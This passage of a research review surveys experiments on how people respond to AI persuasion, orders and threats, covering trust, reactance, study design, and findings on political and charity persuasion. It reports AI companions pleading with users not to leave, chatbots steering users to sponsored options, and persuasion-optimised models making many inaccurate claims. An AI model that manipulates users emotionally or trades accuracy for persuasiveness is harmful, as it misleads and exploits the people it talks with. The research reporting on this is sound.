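# How people respond to persuasive and threatening messages from AI systems

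## Messages from AI systems and how responses are measured

Chatbots, shopping assistants and companion apps increasingly send people messages meant to influence them, such as a campaign chatbot's arguments for a policy, a workplace tool's instruction to file a report, or a companion app's plea for its user to stay. Psychologists, political scientists and marketing researchers study how people respond, mostly through experiments in which paid participants chat with a large language model (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT) and answer questions before and after. Most of the concepts they use predate the technology and come from research on advertising, health campaigns and relations at work.

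### Persuasion, orders and threats

Persuasion is a change in someone's attitude or belief caused by a message. A persuasive message offers reasons, stories or emotional appeals and lets the reader decide, as in "Here is why the town should build a tram." An order relies on the sender's authority and may give no reasons, as in "File the report by noon." A threat adds a penalty that the sender will impose for refusal, as in "File it by noon or I will lock your account." A warning can resemble a threat, but it is a form of persuasion because the sender does not control the harm. For example, a chatbot that describes what smoking does to the lungs may frighten a smoker, but the harm comes from the cigarettes.

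It also matters whose aim the message serves. In most experiments, the AI pursues the aim of its operator, the company or group that deploys it. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) presented its chatbot to participants as outreach from a campaign promoting a policy. The operator can also be a seller. In one condition of *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), people picked the sponsored option 61.2% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from random choice. Other messages seem to come from the AI itself, as when an AI agent (a system that can act on its own, for example by sending emails) writes to a stranger and demands something.

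The recipient usually cannot check what produced a message. For example, the experiment in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) included the line "Please don't leave, I need you!" This sounds like the app's own wish, but a longer chat may also benefit the company that runs the app. The phrase "appears to act on its own" therefore describes only the recipient's impression.

### Four responses that come apart

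If a car's voice assistant tells a tired driver to pull over, she might find its voice irritating (low liking) but trust its sensors (high trust). She might also pull over while still thinking she is fit to drive. Compliance means doing what a message asks, whether or not one's opinion changes, so she has complied without changing her attitude. A study that measured only one of these four responses would give a misleading picture of the other three.

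Researchers measure different responses in different ways. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr asked people to rate how warmly they felt towards the chatbot on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100, and measured attitudes to the policy separately with three questions on a scale of the same length. To measure compliance, researchers need to record an action. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) counted people as having signed a petition only if they went to a separate website, entered their name and email address and submitted the form.

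That study also gives the best evidence for measuring attitudes and compliance separately. Across 15 combinations of AI model and type of conversation, the effect on support for a petition was almost uncorrelated with the effect on signing it (a correlation of 0.05). This is a weak test, because with only 15 data points a true correlation of around 0.5 would still fit the data. But a plausible reason for the low correlation is that attitudes moved mainly among people who did not already support the cause, while signing rose mainly among supporters, who had little room to change their minds but plenty of room to act.

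Reliance is a neighbour of compliance: it means following an AI's advice in a decision, for example against an expert's recommendation. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, had 407 people read an expert assessment of an invented flood barrier and decide whether to approve the budget that the experts recommended. An AI assistant then argued against the experts, and participants decided again. A drop in confidence in the experts counted as persuasion, and a changed decision as reliance. Changes in the assistant's style affected persuasion but had no detectable effect on reliance. (With about 100 people per version of the assistant, a modest effect could easily have gone unnoticed.)

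### What trust consists of

The usual starting point for trust is a paper about workplaces. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, defined it as a willingness to be vulnerable to what another party does, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. For an AI source, this amounts to a willingness to depend on it, based on three perceptions:

- Ability is competence in the matter at hand. A user thinks that a tax chatbot knows the tax code.
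- Benevolence is wanting to do good to the person, apart from any profit motive. The user thinks that the chatbot is trying to lower her bill and would do so even if it earned nobody a commission.
- Integrity is adherence to principles that the person accepts. The user thinks that the chatbot will admit when it does not know.

Mayer and colleagues treat these perceptions as causes of trust, distinct from trust itself. The perceptions can vary separately. A mentor may be brilliant and honest but have no particular attachment to a junior colleague, who will then hesitate to confess a mistake. People also differ in how readily they trust anyone. The survey items in AI studies are often much cruder. One recurring item in research on conspiracy beliefs measures agreement with "I generally trust new AI technologies like ChatGPT", which is closer to a general disposition than to trust in the system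 giving the advice.

The 1995 paper argues that cooperation does not require trust. An employee may work smoothly with a colleague he distrusts if a powerful manager would punish any betrayal. By the same reasoning, when people give in to a machine's threat, that is not evidence that they trust it. The paper also predicts that perceived benevolence will matter more as a relationship develops and evidence of it accumulates. If so, an experiment with one ten-minute chat probably understates how much a machine's apparent goodwill matters to someone who has used it for a year.

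### Two sources of resistance

Reactance is the anger and resistance people feel when a message seems to restrict their freedom. Jack Brehm proposed the theory in 1966, and *Understanding Psychological Reactance* (Steindl, Jonas and colleagues, 2015) reviews later research on it. For example, a man who had planned to update his phone that evening might see "You must update now" and put it off out of annoyance, even though updating is in his interest. *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* (Fransen, Smit and Verlegh, 2015) describes reactance as anger intertwined with counterarguing, and notes that it can produce a "boomerang effect", in which people do less of what the message encourages than they would have without it.

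Persuasion knowledge is a person's awareness that someone is trying to influence them, and how. Friestad and Wright (1994) introduced the idea in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* to explain how consumers cope with advertising and selling. A shopper who reads "only two left at this price" and thinks "they always write that" is using persuasion knowledge. It covers aims as well as tactics. Isaac and Calder (2025) write in *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research* that it includes consumers' assumptions about what marketers hope to accomplish.

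Awareness of being persuaded and anger can occur separately. A person may recognize a sales pitch without feeling angry, or get angry at a blunt order that hides nothing. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr measured both, and average anger stayed between 1.7 and 1.9 on a seven-point scale, even in the group whose awareness of being persuaded had clearly risen. Their chatbot argued politely and gave no orders, so this result may not apply to messages that give orders.

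### The standard experiment

Most of the evidence on AI persuasion comes from one design, which *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) used with 76,977 British adults. Participants gave consent, rated their agreement with statements on a political issue from 0 to 100, and briefly explained their rating. A computer then randomly assigned them to a version of the treatment or to a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Afterwards, everyone rated the same statements again and was told what the study had been about.

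In an invented example, researchers ask 1,000 people how strongly they support a congestion charge, and the average score is 40. Half of them, chosen at random, then chat with an AI that argues for the charge. The other half chat with the same AI about whether cats or dogs make better companions.

| Group | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive chat | 40 | 52 | +12 |
| Neutral chat | 40 | 42 | +2 |

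The effect of the persuasion is (52 − 40) − (42 − 40) = 10 points. It is tempting to report 12, since that is how far the persuaded group moved. But the other group moved 2 points without hearing a word about the charge, and random assignment makes it reasonable to assume that the persuaded group would have done the same. (Because the groups start out alike on average, researchers often just compare the two "after" figures, 52 and 42, and use the first ratings to make the estimate more precise.)

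Those 2 points might come from having to explain an opinion, which can make people reconsider it. They might also come from regression to the mean, the tendency of people with extreme first scores to score closer to the average the next time. Someone whose settled view is about 45 might answer 52 on one occasion and 40 on another. A study that admits only people who score above 50 will include her only if her first answer is unusually high, and her second answer will probably be lower whatever happens in between.

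Researchers who select participants by their initial ratings have to allow for regression to the mean. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested whether an AI could argue people out of conspiracy theories, and kept only participants who rated their theory at 50 or more out of 100. Their second experiment therefore included a control group that talked with an AI about pets, firefighters or the medical system, so that any fall in ratings due to regression to the mean would appear in that group too. The effect can take time to appear. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), control participants who began with high ratings showed no reliable change after five minutes, but their ratings had moved towards the middle by a follow-up more than two weeks later.

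Some published figures lack this correction. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr report that attitudes rose by 12.6 points among people who saw no label on the chatbot. Every group in their experiment talked to the persuasive chatbot, so nobody can tell how much of that rise would have appeared after a chat about an unrelated topic, such as pets. This problem does not affect their comparisons between groups, which were the purpose of the study.

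The choice of control condition also matters. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists the novelty of using an AI and the knowledge of being observed among the threats to such trials. Giving the control group a neutral chat with an AI exposes both groups to these influences, whereas an empty control condition would not.

Using a neutral chat as the comparison does not remove participants' wish to please the researchers. Participants who have just heard an AI argue for a congestion charge may guess what the researchers hope to see, while those who talked about cats have no such clue. Psychologists call these clues demand characteristics. They may be a smaller problem than they sound. In a test with over 12,000 participants that *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) cites, Mummolo and Peterson told people the hypothesis, and treatment effects did not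 change. An effect will also look too large if people who dislike the message drop out before the second rating. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues lost between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants before that rating. When they assumed that none of these people had changed their minds, the results were substantively the same.

An effect of 10 points is an average, so it could mean that everyone moved by 10 points or that one person in five moved by 50 and the rest didn't move. Papers also use "percentage points" for both movement along an attitude scale and the share of people who did something. A 10-point rise in support for a petition is therefore not the same quantity as a 10-point rise in the proportion who sign it.

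### What paid online samples can show

Most participants come from companies such as Prolific and CloudResearch, which connect researchers with people who take surveys for money. Random assignment works as well with these participants as with any others, so the studies can show that a message caused a change among the people who read it. They provide much weaker evidence about who would read it in ordinary life. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues paid about £12 an hour, and acknowledge that this made participants a somewhat captive audience. Outside a survey, people can ignore a campaign's chatbot, and total influence depends on how many people a message reaches as well as on its effect per person, as *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues.

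Screening narrows the sample further. Of the 3,988 people who entered the first experiment by Costello and colleagues, 1,290 remained in the analysis. By far the most common reason for exclusion was not describing a conspiracy theory. Excluding these people makes sense in a study of believers, but it means the result applies to believers who are willing to type out their theory for a researcher.

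Researchers also cannot be sure that every participant is human. In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood showed that an AI could complete online surveys. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) describes a later study that found likely non-human text in under 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies, but in about 16% of 400 from Amazon Mechanical Turk. Prolific funded that study and built the detection tool, and Westwood objects that outsiders cannot test the tool. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), two of whom have worked for or advised Prolific, reply that the alarm treats distinct risks as one. Contamination currently looks like a minor problem on the better platforms, but the evidence comes largely from people with a stake in the answer.

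### Why researchers seldom test real threats

A threat works only if the recipient believes that refusing will lead to harm, and research ethics rules remove most of that risk in advance. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues followed the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's code for research on people, which requires informed consent and lets participants withdraw without reprisal. A participant who can close the browser at any moment and lose nothing is not really under threat. Researchers could deceive participants and explain afterwards, as they do in many persuasion studies, where the participant has at worst heard a one-sided argument. But a convincing threat would require someone to believe, for a while, that an AI was about to expose a secret or empty an account. An ethics committee would have good reason to reject such a study, because explaining the deception afterwards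 would not undo the fear it caused.

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* tested a message fairly close to a threat. Adults who received $3 chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. In one of six conditions, the companion replied with a message of "physical or coercive restraint". Participants could then stay for up to ten more minutes or leave. Because the companion could not physically stop them, the study measured reactions to coercive language alone.

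To study threats, researchers can threaten something small, such as part of a bonus, or ask people to imagine a serious threat and predict what they would do. But a small penalty may only irritate people who would obey if threatened with a large one, and people may be poor judges of how they would act when frightened. Actual incidents involve real stakes, but nobody assigns the victims at random, and victims who come forward may differ from those who quietly paid or ignored the message.

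## The view that conversational AI moves people strongly

Some researchers argue that a short conversation with a language model can change people's political opinions more than most campaign material does, and more than skilled humans do in the same format. The best known are Kobi Hackenburg and Christopher Summerfield of the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests advanced AI), and David Rand of Cornell University. They base this view on three sets of experiments from 2025 and 2026. They explain the effect by saying that AI persuades by supplying a lot of relevant information very quickly.

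Rand was a senior author of both 2025 papers and Hackenburg led two of the three projects, so the agreement between the results is weaker evidence than it would be if the teams were unconnected. However, the samples are very large, and Hackenburg's teams registered their plans in advance and released their data.

### Nineteen models and 707 issues

In the British study described above, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 models, with a model arguing for one of 707 positions on British politics in each conversation. Participants could leave after two turns and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. Averaged across all conditions, a conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points relative to the control group. Among people who initially disagreed with the position, it moved opinion by 15.2 points.

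The total of 76,977 participants is the sum of the samples in the study's three experiments. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, gives a total of more than 42,000 participants. Both numbers can be right if many people took part in more than one experiment, because the sum would count them more than once.

To find out how much the conversation itself mattered, the researchers gave some participants a 200-word persuasive message to read instead. A message by GPT-4.5 moved opinion by 6.9 points, and a conversation with the same model moved it by 3.6 points more. For GPT-4o the gap was 2.9 points. In the United States, however, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. A gap of three points is easy to miss without a very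 large sample, so the British result probably deserves more weight. But the gap could come from the amount of material rather than the back-and-forth, since someone who chats for nine minutes probably reads far more than 200 words.

The study also compared ways of making a model more persuasive. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o that are thought to be the same size differed by 3.5 points, apparently because OpenAI had refined them differently after the main phase of training. The researchers also tried refining models themselves, by training a second model to predict how far each possible reply would shift the participant's opinion. They generated at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one with the largest predicted shift. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to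 about 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

The researchers estimate that combining the most effective model, instructions, training and personal data could have moved opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by about 26 points among people who initially disagreed. These are the highest figures from any well-controlled study in this literature, and they are estimates of what a determined campaign could have done with the technology of early 2025.

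### Three national elections

Presidential candidates are a harder test of persuasion than policies people have hardly thought about, on which they may give way easily. Hause Lin, Rand and colleagues ran this test in *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, published in *Nature*. Before the 2024 US election, they randomly matched Americans with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. They instructed the chatbot to be respectful and stick to facts, and participants knew it would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025). Each conversation had only three rounds of messages, according to Vargiu and Nai's *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025). The researchers repeated the experiment before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland.

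The shifts in the table are for people who initially favoured the other side, and come from Waldron's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (2026). Rand gave the figures for changed voting intentions to the news agency AFP, whose report The Star published as *Studies* (2025).

| Election | Participants | Shift among opposing voters (0–100 scale) | Changed voting intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 2,306 | 3.9 towards Harris, 1.5 towards Trump | about 1 in 25 |
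| Canada, 2025 | 1,530 | about 10 | about 1 in 10 |
| Poland, 2025 | 2,118 | about 10 | about 1 in 10 |

Rand called the Canadian and Polish results shockingly large for presidential politics, but he also pointed out that people may not vote as they intend. If the last column shows raw shares, it includes some people who would have changed their answer anyway.

Waldron describes the 3.9-point shift towards Harris as roughly four times the effect of traditional advertisements tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections. By the same measure, the pro-Trump chatbot's effect was only about one and a half times that of an advertisement. The comparison is also indirect, because the chatbots and the advertisements were tested in different elections. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) criticizes earlier work for lacking direct comparisons. It tests current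 models against standard campaign advertisements and concludes that AI can be a powerful alternative to them.

One plausible reason the American effect was so much smaller is that by the autumn of 2024 most Americans had already heard a great deal about both candidates, so the chatbot had little to tell them. The team's similar experiment in Massachusetts fits this explanation. It concerned a ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs, on which few people probably had settled views, and Vargiu and Nai report effects there of more than ten points. Conversations about policy also moved people further than conversations about a candidate's personality. When the researchers stopped the chatbot from using facts, it became far less persuasive.

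### Against tournament winners, champion debaters and canvassers

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues suggested in 2025 that if information is what persuades people, AI should out-persuade even very good human persuaders because it can produce information almost instantly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people. As each participant arrived, a website randomly paired them with a human persuader, an AI persuader such as Claude, GPT-5.4 or Gemini, or a control AI that talked about something non-political. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was human.

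The human opponents, in ascending order of strength, were ordinary survey-takers on Prolific, the winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament, and 56 debaters who had competed at world championship level. The debaters chose their issues, researched them beforehand, practised on real participants and competed for £1,000 bonuses. A later experiment added 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, half of whom had held around 10,000 or more persuasive conversations. The canvassers earned £140 an hour and received the issues a week in advance.

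In the first two experiments, the AI moved opinion by an average of 13.9 points relative to the control condition. The debaters moved it by 6.0 points less than the AI did. In the third experiment, the canvassers moved opinion by 6.9 points, which was 5.9 points less than the AI. The researchers also looked for exceptional individuals among the laypeople and debaters, but found nobody more persuasive than the AI.

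To help the humans catch up, the researchers then gave 43 debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their own record, and see what the AI would have written at key moments. They still trailed the AI by 4.1 points afterwards. Before this, nobody had told the debaters how persuasive they were, so part of their initial deficit may have come from inexperience with this audience.

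The contest took place on the AI's home ground. Everyone typed, all partners were strangers, and the software prevented people from pasting text or composing a reply while they waited for their partner's message. The researchers had a good reason for this, since a human persuader who pasted in AI-written text would have ruined the comparison. But it also meant that a canvasser who knew exactly what to say had to type it out from scratch, and canvassers usually make their case in person. So the result applies to typed conversation between strangers. It says less about how the same canvasser would do on a doorstep, or how a friend would do by text message. (The paper cites recent studies that found little persuasive benefit from video over text, which makes it less likely that a change of medium alone would reverse the result.)

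### Giving away part of a £1 bonus

Moving a slider on a survey costs people no money, so in their fourth experiment Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues measured donations. They gave 2,888 people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. The AI persuader was Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to explain what an individual donation achieves in practice, a tactic that had done well in the petition study.

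People who talked with the AI gave about 21p more than the control group, while those who talked with a canvasser gave about 7p more. The AI persuaded more people to give something than the canvassers did (by 6 percentage points), and those who gave also gave more (by about 13p). Participants rated the AI above the canvassers on all seven tactics in the survey, including emotional appeal, though the researchers say those ratings may partly reflect a general feeling of having been convinced.

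The paper describes the AI as more than three times as effective as the canvassers. That ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be anywhere between 1.5p and 11.6p. The difference in effect, about 15p, is much more certain, with a plausible range of 11p to 18p. The study also addresses the objection that people in opinion studies change their answers without caring enough to act on them, because its participants gave up money. However, they had received that money from the researchers minutes earlier, and the most anyone could lose was a pound.

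### Why more information might persuade

The proposed mechanism begins with how fast a model writes. In the contest, AI messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while debaters took about a minute and a half to send 54 words. The AI therefore wrote far more over the same number of turns. Much of this text consisted of checkable claims, such as statistics, dates or the outcomes of policies elsewhere, and the AI made about 37 of them per conversation.

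Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues give three possible reasons why more claims would persuade more people, but their data cannot distinguish between them. Each claim might add a little to the effect. A larger number of claims might also be more likely to include the one that matters to a particular reader. For example, someone who is unmoved by ten facts about air quality may change his mind about a congestion charge on learning that it would speed up his bus. Finally, readers may take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case without weighing any of them.

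The 2025 British study, which randomly gave models one of eight instructions, provided the first evidence. Telling a model to supply facts and evidence produced a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Some well-regarded techniques did worse than the plain instruction, including moral reframing (arguing from the listener's own values) and deep canvassing (drawing people out about their experiences). Across the instructions, each additional claim was associated with a further 0.3 points of persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in effects across all conditions.

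The randomly assigned instructions show that asking a model for facts makes it more persuasive. They do not prove that the facts themselves persuade people, because a model given that instruction may also write longer or more confident messages. For a more direct test, the researchers in the 2026 contest made an AI roughly match a human debater's message length and reply time.

| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds before reply | Points behind the unrestricted AI |
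|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | – |
| AI at human length and speed | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
| Uncoached debaters (earlier experiment) | 54 | 95 | 6.0 |

With those limits in place, the AI made about 12 claims per conversation and did no better than the coached debaters. This is the strongest evidence for the mechanism, because the limits changed only how much the model could write and how soon. It is also evidence against the idea that AI has some special psychological power over people, because an AI with that power should have kept part of its lead over the debaters.

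The last row complicates this a little, because the uncoached debaters trailed the AI by 6.0 points, but the AI lost only 4.2 points when it was slowed down. The two figures come from different experiments, so the difference may be noise. Taken at face value, though, they suggest that speed and length explain about two-thirds of the AI's lead over experts who have had no feedback, and that the rest comes from something coaching can teach.

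The test also changed length and speed together, so it is unclear which mattered more. Participants rated the restricted AI about 12 points lower for the strength of its arguments and for how much they had learned, and between 6 and 7 points lower for how enjoyable it was and how well it understood them. Some of the lost persuasion could come from the tedium of waiting a minute and a half for each reply, although the larger drop in the informational ratings suggests that most of it did not.

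A statistical comparison supports the same conclusion. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims predicted 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. After accounting for that number, the researchers detected no difference in effect between human and AI persuaders. The number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of words did. The two can change by different amounts. When Costello and colleagues told an AI to be concise in its conversations about conspiracy theories, it wrote 52% fewer words but made only about a third fewer claims.

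Each extra claim probably adds less persuasion than the one before. At 0.3 points per claim, the restricted AI should have lost 7.5 points by making 25 fewer claims, but it lost 4.2. This is a rough check, because the two studies counted claims with different tools. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used the same persuasion instructions as the 2025 study and counted 2.0 claims per message, against 0.7 in that study. They think the newer model is the most likely reason, but they did not compare models directly. If extra claims do add less and less, tripling their number would not triple the effect, and newer models' tendency to make more claims will matter less than it seems to.

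### The claims need not be true

This mechanism doesn't require claims to be accurate. In the 2025 study, 81% of the models' claims were accurate overall, but the most persuasive conditions tended to be the least accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts, the accurate share of its claims fell from 78% to 62%. They estimate that 30% of claims were inaccurate in the most persuasive combination. According to Waldron, Rand guesses that a model pressed to keep producing facts eventually runs out of true ones and starts inventing them.

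When the researchers explicitly told one model to fabricate information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive, so inaccuracy looks like a side effect of making many claims rather than a cause of persuasion. Troublingly, readers don't seem to notice the inaccuracies. In the 2026 contest, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether participants thought their partner had made things up, and participants felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

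In the election experiments, the chatbots that argued for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, despite instructions to stick to facts. Rand attributes this to the models' training data, because studies have found that right-leaning material on the internet is less accurate on average. If so, a chatbot's operator may spread falsehoods without intending to.

### What personalisation added

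Personalising messages made AI only slightly more persuasive in experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues. Many people's first worry about AI persuasion is that a machine will learn someone's weaknesses and tailor its message to them, a fear that grew out of the claims about "microtargeting" surrounding the consultancy Cambridge Analytica after 2016. The researchers tested personalisation in three ways. They told the model what the participant had thought at the start and why, they trained models on conversations that came with personal details such as age, gender and party, and they used the same details to choose between possible replies. Together these methods added 0.43 points to an effect of about 8.5, and no method added more than 1 point in any experiment.

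Earlier studies had found similar results. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) compared messages GPT-4 had tailored to individual readers with untailored messages and found no detectable difference in their effects. Argyle and colleagues also found no clear benefit from tailoring. The 2025 study is large enough to show that tailoring has a small benefit.

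The information account suggests that knowing who people are helps little because most of them respond to the same facts in roughly the same way. But these experiments gave the models only about a paragraph of personal information. An assistant that has read someone's emails for two years would have far more, and none of this research tested whether that would make it more persuasive.

### How much remains after a month, or ten

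In early follow-ups, a substantial part of the effect lasted for weeks. In the British study, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Rand told AFP that about half had lasted, which is higher than the paper's figures. In the US election experiment, about a third of the effect remained. Rand said that effects lasting a month are unusual in this kind of research.

The latest version of the 2026 paper adds a much longer follow-up. In September 2026 the researchers recontacted everyone who had taken part, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated their opinions again, five to ten months after their conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. People from the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after the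 first, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much they gave.

Some of the effect remained ten months later, which supports the view because it would be hard to explain if participants had merely been telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. The AI's effect also faded no faster than the humans', as it might have if long messages had simply left people too overwhelmed to think of a reply. But only about a seventh of the change survived, which weakens the view. To get the full effect, a campaign would have to reach people shortly before they voted, or keep talking to them. It is not yet known whether the effects of repeated conversations add up, and this matters more for real politics than the size of the immediate effect.

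### What its holders conclude

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues conclude that AI, which could previously only assist professional persuaders, can now replace them in text-based campaigns. They see two ways this could concentrate power. Rich companies, parties and states could deploy the best systems, or the companies that build the systems could decide which positions their models will argue for, which could happen even if every campaign had equal access. A different danger follows from the 2025 study, which showed that a small model, cheap enough for almost anyone to run, can match a leading model from the previous year after some extra training. The original developer's safeguards would not prevent misuse of a model that someone else has modified.

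They also see possible benefits. A local charity that cannot afford canvassers could use AI to make its case as well as a large charity does. People who talk with a persuasive AI may come away better informed if its claims are at least as accurate as those in the leaflets and broadcasts it replaces.

The view is more modest than much of the commentary on it. The most effective configuration moved initial opponents by about a quarter of the scale, which would take many of them from opposition to indecision. None of these papers claims that a chatbot has decided an election or could persuade anyone of anything. Hackenburg and colleagues make no claim about spoken conversation, persuaders the audience already knows and trusts, or decisions with more than £1 at stake. They also concede that people outside a paid study may be unwilling to talk with such a chatbot for 14 minutes.

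## The view that AI influence is limited outside experiments

Most sceptics don't dispute the experimental results, but they object that researchers paid people to talk with a chatbot, whereas a campaign first has to get someone to listen. Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, accepts that models can change minds but calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. He thinks it is difficult to get someone's attention, and harder still to shift an opinion they already have.

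Some of the best support for this view comes from people who ran the experiments. Ben Tappin helped lead the British study that found an average shift of nearly ten points. According to LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds*, he and his co-authors acknowledged that AI is most persuasive in long, information-heavy conversations, which may be very hard to bring about in the real world. The two camps therefore disagree more about how many people will have such conversations than about their effects.

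### Reach and persuasiveness

Tappin's general argument in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* is that reach varies far more than persuasiveness. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, while the most persuasive messages are rarely even tens of times more persuasive than average ones.

The total impact of a message depends on how many people it reaches as well as how much it persuades each of them. Suppose a video shifts its viewers' opinions by an average of 1 point and reaches 2 million people, while a chatbot shifts its users' opinions by 10 points but reaches only 20,000. The video's total effect is 2 million points, ten times the chatbot's 200,000.

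Persuasiveness still matters in this argument, because doubling it doubles the impact on an audience of any given size. But AI's measured advantage over ordinary campaign material is fairly small. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* reports an August 2025 experiment in which four chatbots raised support for letting undocumented immigrants pay in-state college tuition by an average of 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video of under a minute. The chatbots' effect was about one and a half times as large, an advantage a campaign could easily lose by reaching a smaller audience.

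Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that their AI raised more money for charity than professional canvassers did, but they also concede that whether people see a message can matter more than how persuasive it is. They add that logins and identity checks limit whom an AI can contact on digital platforms, and they expect these barriers to grow as AI improves.

### The record of ordinary campaigns

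Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don’t Panic (Yet)*, place AI in a long line of attempts at mass persuasion, most of which achieved little. Candidates, parties and interest groups spent more than $15 billion on the 2024 US elections. Yet Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising and found an average effect of zero on whom Americans voted for in general elections. They also ran nine new experiments, which again averaged zero. In another experiment, about 1.7 million voters saw an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months, and the campaign changed turnout only slightly.

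Simon and Altay explain these results partly by the limits of attention. Voters have a fixed amount of time and already receive more political material than they can read, so they don't take in more of it when it becomes cheaper to produce. People also tend to choose sources they agree with and discount the rest. They argue that the predicted flood of AI persuasion in 2024 mattered much less than older influences, such as politicians' willingness to lie.

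The field experiments are strong evidence that voters are hard to persuade with the usual tools. We can infer less about AI from them, because none tested a ten-minute conversation with a chatbot that can answer every objection with facts. The uneventful elections of 2024 are weaker evidence, because few campaigns had such chatbots to deploy and the models have improved a great deal since.

### From an invitation to a vote

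For a campaign's message to change what people do, they have to see it, pay attention to it, change their view, keep the new view despite opposing messages, and act on it. Losses at each step multiply, so an effect that looks large in an experiment can become tiny in an electorate. The table shows these losses for a hypothetical campaign that advertises a persuasive chatbot to an electorate of one million.

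| Step | Assumed rate | People remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the invitation | 50% | 500,000 |
| Has a proper conversation with the chatbot | 1% | 5,000 |
| Becomes a supporter because of it | 10% | 500 |
| Is still a supporter a month later | 40% | 200 |
| Votes accordingly | 50% | 100 |

The 1% figure comes from *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), for which Chen, Kalla and colleagues advertised a political chatbot on Meta's platforms and offered $1 to anyone who talked with it. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement, 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot.

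The 40% comes from the same researchers' survey experiments, where an effect of about 13 percentage points fell to about 5 points after five weeks. Participants went about their normal lives during those weeks, so the figure already reflects any counter-arguments they came across. A determined opponent might reduce the effect further. The two rates of 50% are guesses. The 10% is a simplification that treats a ten-point effect as ten new supporters per hundred conversations.

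The campaign gains 100 votes per million, or 0.01 percentage points, a thousandth of the effect among people who talked with the chatbot. Most of the reduction comes from assuming that only 1% of people start a conversation, which shrinks the effect a hundredfold, while all the other losses together shrink it tenfold. If the 1% figure is badly wrong, the conclusion is wrong too. The calculation also assumes that people who accept the invitation are as easy to persuade as everyone else, when they might be unusually curious or unusually set in their opinions.

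Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, found no evidence that people stay away because the campaigner is a machine. They asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to imagine an approach from a campaign that disagreed with them on an issue they cared about. Describing the campaigner as an AI chatbot made no detectable difference to their willingness to take part. Average willingness was between 3.5 and 4 on a seven-point scale, which is hard to reconcile with the 0.9% who talked when a real advertisement appeared. Imagining a conversation takes no effort, however, and people scrolling through a feed may not notice the offer.

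Imagining contact from a chatbot did make people more inclined to avoid future campaign contact, by 0.4 points in the United States and 0.5 in Britain. If they act on that inclination, a party that sends chatbots to everyone may reach fewer people the next time.

### What a persuaded voter costs

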